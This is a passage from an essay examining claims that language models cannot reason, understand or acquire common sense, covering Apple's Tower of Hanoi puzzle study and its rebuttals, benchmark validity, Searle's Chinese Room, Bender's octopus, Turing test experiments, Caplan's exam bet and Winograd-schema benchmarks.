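A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On the easiest versions, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder versions, but past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves).

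Two further results suggested that a shortage of space did not fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of its allowance left. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, it failed at about the same point.

*The Illusion of Thinking* concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Because this claim is hedged with "may" and has no deadline, no result could contradict it. Marcus made a bolder claim in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and that if a billion-dollar system could not do it, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

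### The replies

Within days there was a reply, most of it written by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three there is no solution, yet the models got a zero for not finding one.
- The long Tower of Hanoi solutions came close to the limit on the length of an answer, and models sometimes stopped early, writing that they did not want to make the list too long.
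- When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that prints the solution, several models did very well with 15 disks, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The reply's objection about River Crossing is mathematically correct, although the reply also contained errors, some of which Lawsen corrected. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the reply as "an error-ridden joke" and linked to an essay in which Lawsen acknowledged that it had started as one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised version, explaining that these needed a bigger boat, which would change the nature of the puzzle.

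The objection about length is much weaker. An LLM reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40, long before the answer could have reached the limit.

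Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

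The results on River Crossing were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle on which the models Apple tested had collapsed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the River Crossing collapse, one of the two most discussed, was largely due to the choice of models and puzzles, while the other was real.

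The dispute about programs is about what the test was for. Shojaee and colleagues compared their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. The ban is reasonable if the claim is about what a model can do unaided. But then the fair comparison is with unaided people, and Marcus granted that many of them make mistakes with eight disks. He replied that we invented computers for this kind of long, tedious problem. But if computers set the standard, it is hard to see why the model should not be allowed to write a program.

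### What a sudden collapse means

A small, constant error rate per move can produce the same steep fall in accuracy as a limit in understanding. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, independently. It will solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time (0.99^31), the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

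Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors do not fit this simple formula well, because they are not independent. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in a transformer's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier token matters for the next one, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the error can go. When q is 2, it reduces to

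accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If we take c as the number of moves and set r at 1 in 10,000, purely for illustration, accuracy is almost 100% for five disks, 92% for six, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. Nothing special happens to the model at seven disks. The task has simply become long enough for the noise to matter.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list. It fitted most of the results very well, though some deviated systematically and in one case it failed completely. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. Shojaee and colleagues had already ruled out one source of noise by showing that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. The errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe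 arise before that choice, so this result does not count against their explanation.

If accumulating errors are the problem, then correcting them along the way should help, and it does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a fresh call of an LLM, discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

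p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If p is 99% and an answer needs a lead of four votes, the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99%. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

Whether this result refutes the barrier claim depends on the claim's scope. The result refutes the claim that no system built from LLMs can carry out a long procedure exactly, but it leaves open whether a single LLM could do so alone, because people had decided how to divide up the task.

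Newer models can solve harder versions of such puzzles but still collapse as difficulty rises. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty, without tools. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while weaker models often broke down by the third level. No model solved the Water Jug puzzle at level five. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are now well behind the best models, so the levels at which they failed are little evidence of what is possible in December 2026.

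Utsho and colleagues' interpretation of these results is also doubtful. They expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually, and one that relies on pattern matching to collapse suddenly. Yet they also note that if each step is right with probability p, the chance of completing L steps correctly is roughly p^L, which already gives a sharp collapse. The puzzle experiments do support the narrower claim that the LLMs of 2025, working alone and without tools, could not reliably carry out hundreds of repetitive steps.

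### Passing without the ability

Contamination is the best-known reason why a pass can mislead. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) explains that public benchmarks soon end up in developers' training data, and modern LLMs are large enough to memorise much of it. Even a model that has memorised no answers can learn patterns typical of a benchmark's questions, which raises its score without improving its general reasoning.

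The simplest check is to use questions written after the model was finished. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. People did better on the 2025 questions, which suggests they were easier, but the models did worse on them. Contamination of the 2024 questions would explain this. However, each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points, and a small gap could be luck.

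A system can also pass by using a shortcut, a feature of the questions that happens to correlate with the right answer. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which a system had to choose which of two assumptions made an argument work. The language model BERT scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers. They then added copies of the questions with the conclusion negated and the right answer switched, so that these words no longer indicated the right answer. BERT's score fell to about chance. Researchers have similarly changed the names and numbers in arithmetic problems.

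Keeping the test set hidden makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the questions to that company. Developers who may submit many times can also tune their system to the hidden questions by watching the score. Secrecy also doesn't prevent narrow training, in which a developer generates thousands of puzzles of the same kind as the test and trains on those. The resulting skill is real, but it may not extend beyond that kind of puzzle. In the tests by Utsho and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level six, but its performance collapsed early on several other puzzles.

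Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how the designers of LLM benchmarks deal with it. They describe the science of evaluating LLMs as still in its early stages and urgently needing shared standards, and they published a checklist for designers. They warn that an unnoticed weak link between a task and an ability can lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly founded policy.

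*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two standard checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). The Tower of Hanoi seems to do poorly on the first check. GPT-5 Pro was the best of the six models overall, but it failed the puzzle at level four, where the much less reliable DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but we would not expect that order if the puzzle measured general reasoning. Such doubts apply equally to passes and failures, so failing at eight disks should not have convinced anyone that LLMs can't reason if solving 20 would not convince a sceptic that they can.

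### What to settle before the test

Most of the arguments over Apple's paper were about things both sides could have settled in advance. Someone should first confirm that every question has an answer, ideally by solving it. People should take the same test under the same restrictions, to show how well humans do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer guidance on running such comparisons properly. A few easy practice questions in the required format would show whether the system can answer in that format at all.

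Both sides also need to agree on the tools, the length of the answers and the number of attempts, based on what the claim says. A test of whether LLMs can do a certain job should allow whatever tools a company would give them for it, but a test of unaided reasoning should not. To guard against a model passing without the ability being tested, a third party can write new questions, keep them private, and include altered versions as well as a different task that is supposed to need the same ability.

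Elicitation is harder to agree on, because the critic has little reason to work hard to make the system succeed. The work should therefore go to people who want the system to pass, with a fixed budget and practice questions of the same kind as the real ones. The critic should be able to inspect the harness for hand-written solutions. At the end of the agreed period, the developers hand over the finished system and the third party runs it on the hidden questions.

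The length of the challenge period can decide the result. Meyerson and colleagues published their million-move solution five months after Apple's paper. A claim that no system built from LLMs could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks would have survived a one-month challenge but failed a six-month one. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for a claim about a fundamental barrier, since a limit overcome within that time was not fundamental. If a capable team tries for that long and fails, the critic has much better evidence than 25 failures with a single prompt.

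## The claim that machines do not understand

People who say that machines do not understand may have quite different things in mind:

- Conscious grasp is the experience of taking in a meaning, such as the moment when a confusing sentence suddenly becomes clear.
- Connection to the world is the link between a word and what it is about, which lets someone who knows the word "coconut" pick one out on a beach.
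- Reliable use is the ability to apply a concept correctly across many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

A behavioural test can refute the claim that machines cannot use words reliably, but not the claim that they lack conscious grasp, because that claim rules out no behaviour. Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion likewise rules out no behaviour. The claim that machines lack a connection to the world is harder to classify, because no conversation shows directly what a word is connected to. But people who make this claim often add that a system without such a connection will fail at some task, and a test can refute that prediction.

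### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape, copies out the specified reply, and passes it back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, yet Searle understands none of the Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules as a program would understand no more than he does.

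He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

The room is meant to support step 3. According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it, but Searle found that absurd.

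Searle's Chinese room argument relies heavily on our intuition about the room, and the room is a poor picture of a modern program. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for every token. A man doing the multiplications by hand, at one per second, would need about 5,500 years per token. This slowness and size don't refute Searle, but they make it hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a system would understand.

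Searle also considered giving the program a robot body with a camera. He argued that the camera's signals would be more meaningless symbols to the man in the room, so connecting the machine to the world would not have satisfied him.

As Armstrong and colleagues point out, none of this limits what a machine can do. The argument begins with a program that already writes Chinese like a native speaker, and Searle held that even a computer with all the behaviour of a human being would lack true understanding. They did, however, draw three predictions from the intuitions around the argument:

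- Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who worked with hand-written symbols and logic, the dominant approach in 1980, credited their programs with understanding that the programs lacked, and the approach will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions in ordinary software.

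SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, illustrates the prediction about symbols. It could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but its symbol labelled "red" did not give it a concept of redness that would work anywhere else.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged the predictions about philosophy and symbols correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the one about brains. They seem right about symbols, but their verdict on philosophy is doubtful, because neural networks took over mainly thanks to more data, faster chips and better training methods. The paper's example for the prediction about brains was a race to pass the Turing test, which software on ordinary chips has now won. But hardly anyone tried to pass the test with brain tissue, so other things were far from equal.

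### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, without a connection to the world. The claim grew out of a Twitter argument that *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to 2018. Form is the observable part of language, such as strings of letters. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn what speakers use that form to communicate.

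Bender retells their thought experiment in an interview, Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. With unlimited time and memory, it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which, but it has never seen the things A and B talk about. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A describes a coconut catapult and asks what happened when B built one, it can offer only vague praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has two sticks and asks what to do, and the octopus cannot help.

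Unlike Searle, who had started with a finished program, Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn, and their answer implied failures that people could look for. They gave A's message about the bear to GPT-2. According to Bender, the replies were close enough to the topic to be funny but would not have helped anybody. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

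That barrier claim has a clear task and scope, but it was already false when the paper was presented in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got two-digit additions right almost every time and three-digit additions right about 80% of the time.

Language models took a little longer to handle the bear question. GPT-3 was erratic, and one user in the discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reported rerunning about one in four or five inputs to get coherent answers. A leading chatbot in 2026 will immediately give the usual advice, which is not to run, to back away slowly, to look as big as possible, and to use the sticks if a black bear attacks.

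Bender does not think that good answers show understanding. In the interview she says that the octopus's replies succeed only because A is willing to make sense of them. This is a fair account of small talk, but advice that works would save A from the bear no matter how generously A interpreted it. A better objection is that models train on a web full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had never overheard any, so a model might repeat the right answer without being able to work one out.

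The interviewer, Lukas Biewald, objected that he had learned much of his mathematics through words alone. Bender replied that he could do so only because he already had a language, which babies acquire by attending to the same things as the people who talk to them. She asked him to imagine being shut in a vast library containing only Thai books. She suggested looking for an illustrated encyclopedia, because the pictures would connect some of the words to things.

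Bender granted that a voice assistant that sets a timer on request has understood "to a certain extent", because its training linked language to something outside language. She thought a broader test should require action in the world. By that standard, there is a good case that many of today's systems understand. Developers now train models on pictures as well as text, and reward them when the programs they write run. Such models are no longer pure language models, so the octopus argument does not apply to them.

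Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She calls AI a parlour trick. She also rejects claims about "capabilities" that rest on benchmark scores because, she says, nobody has a theory of how the systems produce their answers. She suggests that what others see as reasoning may only be the system modelling which words tend to follow which. It is hard to see what test score would count against this position.

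### Five minutes of conversation

Bender's article also criticises the Turing test, which she thinks rewards the ability to simulate conversation. She argues that we have to imagine a mind behind language to make sense of it, and that we do this even when there is none. Her main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

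Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 students and paid online participants act as questioners and as the humans to be identified. Each questioner messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 56%, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%.

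The result depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% without that persona. The lower score would still have met Turing's forecast, though 25 years late.

ELIZA's score only partly supports Bender. Questioners rejected it more than three times out of four, so they were not fooled by just any program that produced sentences. But it did about as well as GPT-4o, which can do far more, and it beat GPT-3.5 in an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). A test that ranks systems this way mostly measures how much they sound like a person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), questioners spoke to one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time.

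### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT's comprehension with his labour economics midterm, where the answer to a true-or-false question was worth two points and the explanation eight. In December 2022 he predicted that it would get a C−, the grade he normally gives students who repeat slogans but show little comprehension. It got 31 out of 100, a D, as Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

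Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought Caplan was underestimating how fast the systems would improve. Caplan set out the terms of their bet in *AI Bet!* in January 2023:

- By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each.
- Caplan will grade the answers on the scale he uses for students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.
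- If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept.

Caplan relied on a base rate, since he thought that at least 95% of new technologies badly underdeliver on what people promise. Barnett paid in advance, with an adjustment for inflation.

Less than three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett, who is not an economist, had already graded GPT-4's answers himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and found an A, though not by a huge margin. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had expected only a C that year and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on the exam and his suggested answers, because he had posted both on his blog. So he gave it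 an exam from a completely new course, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* he called it "the real deal" after it got the top mark.

He did not concede the bet, since he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, but he gave up the opinion behind it. An operationalized claim ought to work this way. He had said what comprehension would look like, he graded the answers himself, and when the result went against him, he wrote new questions to address the most obvious excuse.

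Other economists' exams gave very different results. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT scored in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics on a standard American test. Yet in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Steven Landsburg reported that even GPT-4 got four points out of 90 on his exam questions, which he blamed on fundamental misunderstandings of basic concepts. We would not expect such a spread from a student, which suggests that we may learn less from an exam about a model than about a person.

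### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) explained why an exam designed for people may not show whether a model understands a concept. A teacher can judge a student's understanding from a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches most of them. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding it. They called this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

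*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to recognise examples of the concept, produce one, or edit a text so that it became one. Failure rates were scaled so that 0 means no errors and 1 means performance at chance level. The average was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for the other two tasks. On yes-or-no questions, 0.55 corresponds to getting about 72% right.

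In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it did not.

In another test, models judged examples that they had produced themselves. GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 on the same scale, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 0.03. This suggests that the inconsistency is not a permanent feature of language models. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date.

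The study makes the claim about reliable use far more precise, but it does not give a rate at which a model should count as understanding. It also relies on the assumption that people who can define a concept can generally use it. Teachers meet students who can't, and Caplan's grading scale includes a grade for such students. To interpret 0.55, we would need the rate for people who had defined the same concepts correctly.

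### Evidence from inside the model

Bender asks for a theory of how the systems produce their answers, and researchers can look for one inside the network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "D3", from the board game Othello. They gave it no board or rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

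The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when it was used on an untrained model. To check that the model used this information, they altered its activity to match a board on which one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

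The Othello model undermines the contrast between modelling sequences and representing what they are about, because it predicts the next symbol by keeping track of the board. But Othello is a very favourable case, since the moves completely determine the board, while no amount of text determines everything about a coconut.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good internal model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

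### Which versions survived

Machines have passed the tests of adding in words and chatting for five minutes and, in substance, Caplan's exams. They passed the addition test and the exams within months of the claims about them, which suggests that the people who made those claims had little idea how far away the limit was.

Of these claims, only Bender's has changed. In 2020 she claimed that no pure language model could do a simple sum. In 2026 she claims that good answers tell us little without a theory of how the system works. Bender could fairly reply that her core argument was always about what meaning is, and that the sum only illustrated it. But that core argument never ruled out any particular behaviour, and the prediction about sums, which did, was wrong. The new version would become testable if she said what researchers would have to find inside a model to change her mind.

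No machine's performance could refute Searle's claim, and he never said otherwise. The claim doesn't help forecast AI progress, though it may matter a great deal to the question of whether machines have minds.

The claim that machines do not reliably use the concepts they can define is still open, but it could be settled. One version would be that before the end of 2028, no model will apply concepts it has correctly defined as reliably as university students do, on a few hundred test items that are new to both.

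## The claim that machines lack common sense

In this debate, common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that speakers leave unsaid because they expect everyone to have it. If a friend says she left her ice cream in a hot car for an hour, she doesn't need to add that it melted. A machine could define "ice cream" correctly, and so seem to understand the phrase, without inferring that it melted. Common sense also differs from skill in reasoning, since this inference takes only one step. The hard part is knowing which of the many facts about cars, heat and ice cream matters.

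Sceptics have argued that machines cannot get common-sense knowledge, either because people could never finish typing it in or because nobody bothers to write it down.

### The box in the pen

The first argument is older than Dreyfus's criticism of early AI. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator may need a different word for each. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

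Translation researchers had hoped to settle such cases from context. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the field, had suggested that a reader could tell what a word means by seeing enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world, since the story contains no information about the size of anything.

His colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

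Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that whole articles might contain none. But if they occur at all, a translation service that promises human quality needs a human editor, so he recommended partial automation. In 1960 he ruled out anything better only for the foreseeable future. But Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the work of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

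Translation then improved by a route he had not considered. In *Yann LeCun*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that across AI, engineers start by building everything by hand, then let a program learn a small part of the task, and finally train one neural network to do all of it. foldl.me's *language is the next frontier* dates the first exciting results in neural translation to around 2014. A translation network learns from millions of sentences paired with human translations. It adjusts its weights to capture whatever helps it predict the translation, including which things people tend to put inside which others, so nobody gives it a table of sizes.

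The best LLMs now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. Their training data probably included discussions of it, but they also handle newly invented sentences of the same kind. So Weaver's idea worked once it was applied by a network trained on a very large amount of text. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge from outside the passage, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to compile it. The staff of the Cyc project have been entering everyday facts by hand since 1984, an approach that LeCun called "basically hopeless".

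### Winograd schemas

Bar-Hillel had offered a single sentence. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a whole test of this kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history, in which several of them took part. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
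- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test gives the machine one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the machine must identify what "it" refers to.

The designers used pairs to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Any other clue that ignores the changed word fails in the same way. To stop the changed word from giving the answer away, the designers also banned pairs in which it is commonly associated with one of the nouns. They would reject a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since a program could get the answer by counting how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together.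 They concluded that only a system with common sense could approach the human score of about 95%.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis could write about three an hour, and the usual test set has only 273 sentences. The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Its qualifying round used 60 pronoun problems from published writing, which were easier to collect. The best of the six systems scored 58%.

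Three years later, machines were close to the human level. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score better than chance on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019, a system by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5%. That November, a version of Facebook's language model RoBERTa reached 90.1% after extra training on similar problems.

Some of the schemas broke the designers' rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" removed or repaired. People remove trees and repair roofs, so word associations are enough to work out what "it" means. Researchers found this flaw in 37 of the 273 sentences. But a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so the flaw cannot explain scores of 90%. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Yanai Elazar and others also blamed lax scoring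 and knowledge leaking in from huge training sets. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these problems.

In February 2011 Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that people would invent "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for these sentences without solving the problem of understanding. The next year the researcher Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on the test would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. By 2022 their answer was no. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that they had been wrong to think a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and so wrong to treat the test as a measure of common sense.

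The paper moves the claim to a new test, but it explains what failed and why, which most people don't do. It suggests replacing Winograd schemas with free-form questions about long documents, or with new tasks that a system must carry out from verbal instructions. Chatbots now routinely do both, but the proposal set no passing score, so nobody can say whether they have passed.

### Filtering out the easy questions

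Other researchers responded by making the test bigger and harder. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, and gave them randomly chosen how-to articles as starting points to vary the topics. Other workers checked the results, leaving 53,000 usable questions.

The team then applied adversarial filtering, which uses a model to find questions that give away their own answers. Their version works like this:

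1. Train RoBERTa on a small share of the questions, then use it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answers from those numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
3. Have each classifier guess the answers to the questions it did not train on.
4. Find the questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, and discard the 500 easiest.
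5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

The filter caught patterns that people had missed. In one discarded pair of questions, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey likes, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. About 12,300 questions survived the filter. People got 94% of them right, and the best model got 79.1%.

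Filtering, however, sometimes removed only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the surviving questions lacked the counterpart that keeps simple shortcuts from working. It also removed the questions easiest for a RoBERTa-based system, so RoBERTa's low score partly reflects how the team chose the questions. The discarded questions made good training material. The model that scored 90.1% on the original schemas was Sakaguchi and colleagues' own, trained on WinoGrande.

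HellaSwag, another 2019 benchmark, consists of 70,000 unfinished descriptions of everyday situations, according to CodeSOTA's *Commonsense Reasoning*. The system has to choose the most sensible ending for each. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that fooled other models but seemed absurd to people. People scored over 95%, while the best model scored under 48%.

Models soon scored above 90% on both benchmarks. UNICORN had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande by 2021, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in 2023. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a lower score for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, 87.5% with only a few worked examples. A filter built around one generation of models evidently does not keep a test hard for the next generation.

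### Marcus and Davis's questions

Marcus and Davis took the simpler approach of making up questions and seeing how the models responded. Marcus began posting GPT-2's failures in autumn 2019. Some of his prompts, which *My Bet* reproduces, named the place where a speaker grew up and left GPT-2 to supply the language. GPT-2 described someone from Hamburg as fluent in English. Marcus called GPT-2 a huge test of the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and concluded that the idea had so far failed.

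In August 2020 he and Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so they tried about 150 examples through someone who had it. They sorted the failures into types, including physical, biological and social reasoning. In one example, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean and very stylish. GPT-3 continued the story by having him wear the bathing suit to court.

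Two years later Scott Alexander gave six prompts that GPT-3 had failed to a newer version, which got four of them clearly right. It still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the questions were only illustrations, and that what mattered was whether the general kinds of failure persisted. He also said that OpenAI might have put the published questions into the training data. New failures were still easy to find. Users had just discovered that GPT-3 did better if they added "Let's think step by step", and on his first attempt Davis found a question where this didn't work. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, because a new cow must first be born.

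Davis also noticed that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version got wrong, so Alexander could not have seen whether any other answers had got worse. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get about half of its failed questions right on a retest, even though it hadn't improved. When Davis reran the full set, he found fewer wacky answers, but the overall improvement was much smaller and some answers had got worse.

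The critics' own method has a similar weakness. Marcus offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures within a day. If GPT-4 got only 2% of their questions wrong, they could expect about six failures from 300 questions. They might therefore win the bet even if GPT-4 made fewer silly mistakes than most people.

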